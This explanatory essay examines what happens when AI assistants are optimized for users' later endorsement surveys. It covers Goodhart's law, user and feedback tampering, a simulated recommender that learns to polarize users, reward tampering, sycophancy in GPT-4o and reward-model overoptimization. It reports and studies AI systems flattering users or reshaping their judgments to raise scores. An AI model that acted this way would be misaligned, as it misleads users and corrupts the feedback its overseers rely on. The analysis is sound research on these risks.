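# What happens when AI assistants are optimized for users' later endorsement

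## What endorsement surveys ask, and how their answers become targets

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude want to know whether their products do people any good, and one way to find out is to ask users. Usually they ask right away, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath an answer. They can also wait days or weeks, then ask people whether they are glad they relied on the assistant or regret it. These responses are only information about the product until developers use them to choose which version to release or to train the next one. The assistant then starts to change in whatever way makes the responses more favourable. It may become more helpful, but it may also lead users to judge the same help more kindly, or change which users respond.

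Imagine a study assistant for university students taking statistics. Thirty days after a student signs up, the app shows her one question: is she glad she relied on the assistant as she did?

### What the answer measures

A student gives a *reported endorsement* when she says, after using the assistant, that using it was good for her. A *regret question* asks whether she wishes she had used it less, differently or not at all.

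Reported endorsement is easy to confuse with three related quantities. *Immediate feedback* is a rating given during or right after a conversation, such as a student's thumbs-up for a worked solution that she then copies out. *Engagement* is how often and how long she uses the app, and she may open it daily because she can no longer start a problem without it. *True benefit* is how much using the app helped her, whatever she later says about it. This includes how much better she understands regression than she would have without the app, which nobody can observe directly because she did use it. The developer therefore uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

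On the life satisfaction theory of wellbeing, a life goes well for a person to the extent that she is satisfied with it, so her own verdict would not be a mere proxy for her wellbeing. Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, notes that the theory is prominent outside philosophy and argues against it. He finds satisfaction surveys useful but not the ideal measure of wellbeing. Even a defender of the theory would struggle to apply it to the study assistant, because the student is judging an app rather than her whole life, and her answer may rest on a false belief about how much she has learned.

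### Why developers would want a later answer

Waiting is attractive because people sometimes like an answer and later wish they had not acted on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of both the approval and the later regret in records of Claude conversations. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", the potential to leave a user with distorted beliefs, value judgments that are not really her own, or actions that do not fit her values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The researchers also found users who had sent messages that the assistant drafted for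 them and later regretted it, using phrases like "it wasn't me".

A survey a month later could capture regret that an immediate thumbs-up misses. The study doesn't show that it would, because all its ratings were immediate and its evidence of regret comes from what some users happened to mention in a chat, not from a survey. Privacy limits also confined the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow one person from approval to regret. They add that the high ratings may instead reflect a robust desire to defer.

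A delay also helps only if the user learns the outcome in the meantime. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating that a user gives after seeing how things turned out, or a simulation of how they might. Her answer to the 30-day question is hindsight feedback if the statistics exam falls on day 20, but if the exam is on day 45, she hasn't taken it yet and can only report an older impression.

### How a score reaches the model

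Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. Engineers fine-tune the model on good responses written by people or existing models, then run reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A score used this way is called a *training reward*. OpenAI combines several rewards, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

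People cannot rate every response a model writes in training. Sharma and colleagues explain that a common solution is to collect a limited number of human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. They call this second model a preference model; the more general name is *reward model*. They add that most of the data used to train such models captures short-term preferences.

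A 30-day survey is hard to use in this kind of training because the student gives one answer for a month of sessions, and that answer doesn't show which sessions led to it. One workable scheme would be to attach her answer to all of her transcripts, train a reward model to predict the answer from a transcript, and reinforce the responses for which it predicts that the user will be glad. The assistant would then be learning to raise the predicted answer, which could differ from what the student would actually report, and her report could also misjudge how much she benefited.

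A simpler way to use the answers is an *A/B test*, which doesn't change the model's weights. The developer gives one version of the product to some users and another version to others, normally at random, and compares the averages. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns.

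A survey score can therefore do three jobs:

- As a *monitoring metric*, staff watch it but use it neither in training nor to choose between versions.
- As a *launch metric*, it helps to decide which version users get.
- As a training reward, it changes the model itself.

These uses of the score differ in *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly training or selection pushes behaviour toward a high score. Choosing the better of two finished versions applies a little. Reinforcement learning applies far more, because it repeats the push over many responses and can produce behaviour that no engineer proposed. Monitoring applies none, as long as nobody acts on the score.

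That last condition is hard to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic (too ready to tell users what they want to hear). The company used immediate feedback for all three purposes. Thumbs ratings supplied an additional reward signal in training, and favourable reactions in the A/B test counted towards the decision to launch. After the release, staff monitored user feedback among other signals, and what they saw led them to bring back the older version. The figures they were monitoring had therefore helped to choose between versions.

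### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said about later judgments

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in late April 2025, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would revise how it collects and incorporates feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", rather than whether people liked an answer in the moment.

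The August post only partly breaks with engagement as a measure of success. OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that people come back to what is useful. They often do, but a student who cannot start a problem alone also comes back, and counting return visits does not distinguish her from a student who is learning fast.

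*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. Most users of a study assistant are in the second situation, because they show that they want to learn by signing up.

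The constitution's phrase "would endorse on reflection" refers to the judgment a person would reach if she thought the matter over, whereas a survey on day 30 records the answer she actually gave, which she may have considered for only a few seconds. Her answer is at best a proxy for endorsement on reflection, which is itself only one view of what true benefit is.

The statements from OpenAI and Anthropic do not establish whether either company trains its assistants on users' answers to later surveys. OpenAI's promise to "incorporate" feedback suggests a training reward, but its talk in August of better measurement would fit a launch metric or a monitoring metric equally well. Neither OpenAI post specifies a survey, a question or an interval, and "long-term user satisfaction" could just as well mean subscription renewals. Both posts are also more than a year old, and practice may have changed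 since. Anthropic says that its constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, so reflective endorsement is part of Claude's training, but as a written standard for Claude to apply. The constitution's passage on reliance mentions no survey of users. The training OpenAI has documented uses immediate feedback, though training on a 30-day survey would be a natural next step from what it has promised.

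### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about turning a measure into a target comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks in several countries set targets for measures of the money supply because those measures had moved together with inflation. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The oil shock of 1973–74 would have disturbed it anyway, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the lesson, partly as a joke, at a conference in Sydney in 1975, and it is usually cited to his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Goodhart (2006) repeated the wording that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

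*Goodhart's law*, applied to assistants, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) connects this to machine learning. Training a deep network means improving a numerical measure of performance, so the measure is the target by definition. Reinforcement learning always optimizes its score, whereas a central bank could monitor the money supply without using it as a target.

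The law describes a tendency and doesn't specify how far a given score can be optimized before it becomes misleading, which depends on which of four known forms the failure takes. It also doesn't imply that a targeted score is worthless. Students who say they are glad probably did learn more, on average, than students who say they regret it, so a developer who picks the version with the gladder students will often pick the better one.

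Paul Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, described this worry in a way that closely fits endorsement surveys. In *What failure looks like*, he contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals they resemble, such as improving someone's reported life satisfaction versus actually helping that person live a good life. Trying many strategies and keeping those that improve the measurement works for the first kind of goal but not the second, which requires some understanding of why an action would do good. He argues that machine learning widens the gap between our ability to pursue the two kinds of goal, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies.

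He offers this as an argument, without data, and concedes that for a while people can keep up by noticing problems and improving their proxies. Asking after 30 days instead of 30 seconds is one such improvement. In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the intermediate stage would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo much of the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks. The disagreement depends largely on whether people can still see the gap between the proxy and the goal, which the study assistant's developer can do only with evidence besides the survey.

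### Three ways for the score to rise

Suppose 1,000 students sign up, 400 of them answer the 30-day question, and 280 of those say they are glad, giving a score of 70%. A new version of the assistant then raises the score to 80%. Three quite different sets of events during the month could each lead to that same score.

| What changed | Answered | Glad | Score | How much students learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
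| Nothing (old version) | 400 | 280 | 70% | as before |
| More benefit | 400 | 320 | 80% | more |
| Changed judgment | 400 | 320 | 80% | as before |
| Changed respondents | 350 | 280 | 80% | as before |

The developer hopes for *more benefit*. For example, the new version makes students attempt a problem before it shows a solution, and 40 students who would have regretted their month with the assistant now have reason to be glad of it.

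With *changed judgment*, the same 40 students learn no more than before but come to think more highly of the help they got. The assistant may have told them every week how much progress they had made, or let them conclude that nobody really understands regression. *User tampering* means raising the score by changing users' preferences, beliefs or standards instead of serving them better. Not every change of judgment is tampering, because good teaching changes standards too. A student who finally understands confidence intervals may see how shallow her first three weeks were and answer more harshly, so a real improvement in the assistant can lower its score.

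With *changed respondents*, no student learns more or changes her mind. Fifty of the 120 who regretted their month don't answer, so 280 of the 350 who do answer, or 80%, endorse it. Some of the fifty may have ignored the question, which produces *nonresponse bias*, the error that occurs when people who answer differ from those who don't. Others may have deleted the app by day 20. If the survey goes only to people who still have the app, the result is *survivorship bias*, the error of counting only those who kept using the product.

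All of this can happen without the assistant intending to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, whichever route led to that score, and a real update would probably mix all three routes. Sharma and colleagues found the same ambiguity with immediate feedback. Among the conversations that Claude users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Their possible explanations include a shift in which users submit ratings and a change in how much users trust AI.

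## Formal models of the incentive to change the user's judgment

When the share of glad students rises, the developer can't tell from the score whether the assistant taught them more or changed how they judge it. Several researchers have used mathematical models to work out when a system benefits from changing how its judge evaluates it. They were considering simulated agents, news recommenders and AI assistants in general, not surveys sent weeks later, and the one simulation of users discussed below rewards immediate clicks. Their reasoning still applies to a 30-day survey, because in both cases the system can affect the person whose reaction becomes its reward.

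### Two routes to a glad answer

A *causal influence diagram* shows what can affect what when a system makes decisions. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use squares for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides.

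For the study assistant, start with a square for its behaviour during the month. Add a circle for the outcome, meaning how much statistics the student learns. Add another for her beliefs and standards: how much she thinks she has learned, and how much she thinks a month should teach her. Her survey answer gets a circle too, and the reward that the developer computes from it gets a diamond. The assistant's behaviour affects what she learns, which affects what she believes about her progress. But the assistant also talks to her, so its behaviour affects her beliefs directly. That leaves two routes to the reward:

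- Help: behaviour → outcome → beliefs and standards → answer → reward
- Tampering: behaviour → beliefs and standards → answer → reward

Honest communication can also change the user's judgment directly, without going through the outcome. An assistant does this when it correctly tells a student that she still misreads p-values. The developer therefore can't just remove all direct influence, and needs another way to separate legitimate influence from manipulation.

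In this framework, a system has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Everitt and colleagues show that a system can have such a goal for a given circle only if the circle lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. The student's beliefs lie on such a path, so whether the system has an incentive to change them depends on the probabilities and rewards in the model.

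The word "goal" doesn't imply that the system wants anything or understands the diagram. Everitt and colleagues remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", and leave open whether a system needs advanced causal reasoning to act on these incentives.

### How the worse version wins

Suppose the developer runs an A/B test of two versions, and every student answers the survey. The first version coaches honestly. It benefits 60% of its students, and 90% of those endorse it, as do 20% of the rest. The second version spends some of its time shaping how students judge their progress. It benefits only 50% of its students, and 90% of those endorse it, but so do 60% of the rest.

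| Version | Benefited | Endorsed, of those who benefited | Endorsed, of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 60% | 90% | 20% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% |
| Shaping judgments | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% |

A developer who chooses by score releases the second version, which helps fewer students. Its weaker teaching lowers its score by 7 points, because ten students in every hundred move from a group that endorses at 90% to one that endorses at 20%. More favorable judgments from the half who didn't benefit then raise the score by 20 points. A much smaller effect would have been enough, because the second version scores higher than the first if more than 34% of the students it didn't help endorse it.

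In both versions, students who say they are glad are more likely to have benefited than those who don't, so checking that endorsement correlates with benefit wouldn't expose the problem. But endorsement is stronger evidence of benefit in the honest version, where 87% of endorsers benefited, than in the other, where only 60% did.

No engineer has to intend this. The second version might differ only in its warmer tone, which someone added because it seemed friendlier, and it would still win the A/B test.

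The reward doesn't favour bad teaching in itself. A version that benefited 60% of students and shaped judgments just as strongly would score 78%. Students benefit less when helping them competes with shaping their judgments, for example because reassurance takes up practice time or because students are less glad after hearing about their mistakes.

### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

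In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied systems that choose news items by reinforcement learning and are rewarded for signs of engagement such as clicks. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for opinions that the recommender can't observe, and an arrow into it, because what people read can change what interests them.

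Kasirzadeh and Evans then define user tampering in two stages. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect those hidden opinions. The recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This definition is broad enough to include a recommender that gets people interested in good science writing so that they will click more later, although it might be serving them better.

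To see whether an ordinary algorithm would learn to tamper with users, they simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Seeing posts from the opposite side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%. They based this effect loosely on studies of polarization on social media. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation and learns to take the action with the highest estimate.

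With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify what they liked. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they were by then more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. A hypothetical example shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing posts were enough to bring him to the 75% limit, those ten would get 1 click and the other twenty would get 15, for a total of 16.

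The centrist user got recommendations that matched his initial preferences, because the recommender had no way to polarize him in the simulation. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization effect into the simulation, so their result doesn't show how strongly real people would respond. They acknowledge that it shows tampering is possible but reveals less about how tampering would look in practice. The algorithm found the three-phase strategy by itself, and kept finding it when retrained, even though a crude rule of showing random posts for the first third and then posts from whichever source had done best earned similar rewards. A small advantage can evidently be enough for a thorough optimizer. But Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy,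 and they said that the deep-learning version used at industrial scale offers no such guarantee.

### When the answers train a reward model

In the simulation, a click always earns the same reward, and only the user changes. If the developer trains a reward model on people's judgments, the system can also affect what the reward model learns. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, calls this *feedback tampering* and defines it as "influencing users that train a learned reward model".

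Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate the broader problem of tampering with a reward function. The designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent passes a square where a user corrects the function. Other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

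An assistant can influence the student answers from which the reward model learns, even though it can't directly control a student's judgment. If a student's standards slip and they rate empty reassurance highly, the reward model learns to score it highly too. The developer then uses that reward model to train the assistant for all students, including those who never answered a survey. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that keeps learning while it acts, whereas assistants often learn in separate rounds from data already collected. The researchers expect many of their results to hold in that setting too, but leave the details open. They also propose training designs that remove the incentive under stated assumptions.

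### Which version of the student should judge

A student may want one thing in week one and another in week four, partly because of what the assistant did in between. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of those preferences the assistant should serve. In their model, a person's cognitive state $\theta_t$ at step $t$ includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. The system's actions can change this state as well as the outside world, so she may rate the same event differently at different times.

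A 30-day survey comes closest to what they call the *final reward* objective, which has the system maximize

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation. $R_{\theta_H}$ is the rating the person gives in her final state, $\theta_H$, so she judges the whole period as the person she has become. Like a later survey, this objective is appealing because people's evaluations generally improve with time. But the system can influence who she becomes, and Carroll and colleagues call the objective "carte blanche for influence incentives".

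In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure to them at −100. The exposure turns him into a believer, who rates further exposure at +100. If the system is scored by Bob's rating at each step, it starts with a loss and needs a few steps to make up for it. If it is scored only by Bob's final opinion, converting him raises the score from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of having been converted.

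Asking Bob beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. Another character, Derek, dreams of being a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, set out here for the study assistant:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
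| Real-time | The student's at each moment | It can pay to change her early and collect approval later |
| Final | Hers at the end, for the whole period | It ignores all her earlier views |
| Initial | Hers at the start | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | What hers would have been at each point without the assistant | It gives up on improving her judgment beyond that |
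| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, provided the assistant hasn't altered how her judgment develops | It may allow almost nothing |
| Myopic | Hers now, for the current step only | Some influence pays immediately |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every judgment she could come to hold; none may rate the assistant worse than inaction | It may allow only inaction |

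Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They support this with small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. In one example, with much the same structure as Bob's, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired user until she is energized and welcomes the nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of Bob's conversion, so the difference must come from something outside the model.

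### Training on one conversation at a time

As a precaution, the developer could train the assistant on single conversations, so that it never learns to plan a month-long effort to influence the student. This fails if the developer rewards each conversation based on the student's answer on day 30, because the reward then includes the conversation's long-term effect.

Suppose that in the first round, students whom the assistant told in week one that nobody really understands regression are gladder on day 30. The reward model then predicts a high score for conversations containing that remark, so the next version makes it more often. The developer collects new answers from students who have used this version all month, then trains again. The new predictions include the effects of what this version does later in the month, so a remark in week one can be rewarded even if it works only in combination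 with another in week three. Although each training step optimizes conversations individually, over several rounds the assistant can learn a strategy that spans many of them.

Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining a system on a long-term score amounts to full reinforcement learning over the whole period the score covers. Like a standard reinforcement learning method, the retraining estimates the long-term value of each action under the system's current behaviour, switches to the actions with the highest estimates, and repeats. Their real-world example is YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose videos one at a time but based each choice on a prediction of how long the user would keep watching in that session.

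The argument requires repeated rounds and fairly accurate predictions. With only one answer per student per month, the predictions would be poor at first, and the assistant might never find the more complex strategies. Simple influence doesn't require repeated rounds, because an assistant can flatter a student within one conversation.

### When changing judgments doesn't pay

Influencing a user usually lowers the assistant's reward at first, because it could have spent the time on something that earned reward sooner. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simple case in which a person has only two cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and she can't return to her first state. If influence raises the average reward per step by more than some fixed amount, it is the best strategy over a long enough period, because the loss happens once and the gain continues. Suppose lowering a student's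 standards reduces her first monthly rating of the assistant by 10 points and raises each later one by 4. The assistant loses 2 points in total over three months but gains 2 over four. If the developer sends only one survey, on day 30, the score doesn't include an early dip in her opinion.

The best argument for surveying users later is that the delay can also remove an incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement at first and then erodes users' trust in the recommendations. A system chooses clickbait if it looks only one step ahead but avoids it if it looks further. Similarly, a student who hears every week that she is doing well and then fails her exam on day 20 may answer the survey more harshly than if she had heard the truth.

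A model may also never discover tampering, since training can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries. This offers some protection against elaborate manipulation, but less against praise and reassurance, which are common in the text language models learn from. Experiments that train language models on simulated users' ratings test this more directly.

Finally, the effect may be too weak to matter. If the students who didn't benefit have just seen their exam grades, the assistant's remarks might raise endorsement among them from 20% to only 30%. The version that shapes judgments would then score 60%, which is lower than honest coaching. Random variation in an A/B test can also hide small effects. With 400 answers for each version, chance typically moves the difference between the scores by about 3 points, which hides small real improvements too.

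### Reflective endorsement as a limit

Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran (2026) turn a similar idea into a mathematical constraint in *Constructive Alignment*. Their assistant tries to increase its estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to several constraints. One of these, *reflective endorsement*, requires $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$ to stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$, where $\tau$ is everything that happened up to time $T$ and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at that time. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back, and it is high if she thinks a readily available alternative would have been better.

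An assistant has less incentive to raise endorsement when endorsement is a limit rather than a reward, because once it is within the tolerance, it gains nothing by raising endorsement further. But the limit still relies on the person's judgment after the assistant has influenced her. Kanwal and Tran apply the limit to one person's history. A developer who adapted it to a survey might require that no more than 30% of users fail to endorse the assistant. In the worked example, honest coaching fails this test because 38% of users don't endorse the assistant, while the version that shapes users' judgments passes with 25%.

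Kanwal and Tran propose a second limit, *bounded influence*, which restricts how far and how fast the assistant may shift a person's preferences compared with a baseline, which in education might be a human tutor. Another, *epistemic integrity*, requires that the assistant not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences. This would rule out falsely telling students that nobody really understands regression, but not persuading a student that she should want only a bare pass, because that changes her standards without giving her a false belief about the facts. Bounded influence would have to rule that out, but it could fail to do so if the developer averaged over users whose preferences moved in opposite directions, as they did in the simulation of left-wing and right-wing readers.

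Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch. They report no experiments and leave open how to measure each quantity and where to set the tolerances. The proposal protects against tampering mainly through its limits on influence and factual error. To enforce those limits, the developer needs evidence about students' beliefs and standards from a source other than asking students whether they are glad.

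## How much optimization an endorsement score can bear

A developer who can't measure how much an assistant influences its users can still decide how strongly to optimize for the endorsement score. Light optimization usually leaves students better off, but strong optimization may leave them worse off. The level at which it becomes dangerous depends on why the score doesn't match the actual benefit to students.

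### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal. Each could affect the study assistant.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because the version with the highest score also tends to have a large error in its favor. Suppose the developer builds 32 equally good versions, each of which 70% of students would endorse in the long run. With 400 answers per version, the top one would typically score near 75% by luck alone. If the developer releases it, the next survey will probably come back at about 70%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because no proxy is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same four forms, suggests that it is the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The correction gives the developer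 a realistic forecast but can't show which version is best.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. In the first month's transcripts, students who got more encouragement may also have practised more. A reward model trained on those transcripts learns to favour encouragement, and reinforcement learning then produces an assistant that praises every attempt, even wrong ones. No student in the original data used such an assistant, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether students who get more praise would still practise more.

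*Causal Goodhart* occurs when an intervention changes the process that connected the proxy to the goal. A student's answer reflects her learning as long as she bases it on her own experience. If the assistant sends her a glowing summary of her progress on day 29, her answer may improve without her having learned any more statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of intervention metric manipulation, and much user tampering is of this kind.

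*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when someone with different aims responds to the measure. If the developer pays the product team according to the score, the team may move the survey to the day after an easy unit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A sufficiently capable assistant could also become the adversary if it had its own aims and recognized how the survey affected its training.

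### Choosing the best of 32 versions

A small model shows how much benefit the developer gets by selecting on the score. Each version of the assistant has a benefit $B$, meaning how much it helps its students, and a distortion $M$, meaning everything else that raises its score, such as flattery, luck or a change in who answers. The developer sees only the sum:

$$R = B + M.$$

Assume that $B$ and $M$ are independent and normally distributed around zero. $B$ has a standard deviation of 1, so one unit is a typical difference in benefit between versions. If $M$ has standard deviation $s$, then the score has standard deviation $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The largest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.07 on average, so picking the top scorer gives

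$$\text{score gain} = 2.07\sqrt{1+s^2}, \qquad \text{benefit gain} = \frac{2.07}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

Benefit accounts for a fraction $1/(1+s^2)$ of the variance in scores, and on average the same fraction of any gain in score is a gain in benefit. When $s$ is 1, the score rises by 2.93 and benefit by half as much, 1.46. When $s$ is 2, the score rises by 4.63 and benefit by a fifth as much, 0.93. More distortion therefore makes the score rise more even though benefit rises less. Both choices are still better than picking a version at random, which would gain nothing on average.

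That changes if distortion does harm. Suppose each unit of $M$ also reduces true benefit by half a unit, because reassurance takes up practice time. True benefit becomes $B - M/2$, and the score, which is true benefit plus $M$, becomes $B + M/2$. If $s$ is 3, the score's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 9/4} \approx 1.80$, so the winner's score rises by 3.73. The covariance between true benefit and the score is $1 - 9/4 = -1.25$, so true benefit changes by $2.07 \times (-1.25/1.80) = -1.44$.

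| Standard deviation of $M$ | Benefit lost per unit of $M$ | Change in score | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.93 | +1.46 |
| 2 | 0 | +4.63 | +0.93 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +3.73 | −1.44 |

With a loss that large, selection starts to do harm once $s$ exceeds 2. Higher-scoring versions are then worse on average even before any selection, so a developer could discover the problem by measuring learning across enough versions. Comparing students within a single version might not reveal it, as with the version that shaped judgments in the earlier A/B test.

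Selecting from more versions makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. With 1,000 versions instead of 32, the factor of 2.07 becomes 3.24, and every change in the table grows by the same proportion. The model therefore can't produce a benefit that rises at first and later falls, which is the pattern researchers found when they optimized language models.

### Overoptimization curves

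To plot such a pattern, researchers need a measure of optimization pressure. One is the number of candidates. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model drafts $n$ answers and a reward model picks one, as researchers have done with 32 drafts and Anthropic's preference model. Reinforcement learning has no comparable $n$, so researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started:

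$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the new model often writes things the original almost never wrote. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 2.5 nats for 32 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

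Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality as the divergence grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its "gold" score as the truth. The judge compared pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of its verdicts. They then optimized a language model against each proxy. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

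$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain erodes. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

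"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. It also warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-$n$ did, both before and after the peak, and some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

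These judgments concern single responses, so they resemble immediate feedback more than a survey a month later. If the developer trains a reward model to predict day-30 answers, Gao's curves describe how predicted endorsement separates from actual endorsement. Actual endorsement can also separate from benefit, which the gold score doesn't measure. Gao and colleagues named this kind of mismatch, between the judge's labels and what people really want, as the main limitation of their work. They also thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and advised caution in extrapolating to more capable ones.

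### When a few errors are enormous

In the normal model, huge distortions almost never happen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when they do in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They also write the score as true value plus error, and ask whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

If the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can provably reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no gain in true value. It only has to produce an extremely overrated reply occasionally. Suppose one bizarre reply scores a million points, and the original model writes it once in ten million conversations. A new model that writes it once in 100,000 raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0001 nats. Developers commonly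 add a *KL penalty* to the reward to keep the model close to its starting point, but the penalty for such a small change would be tiny.

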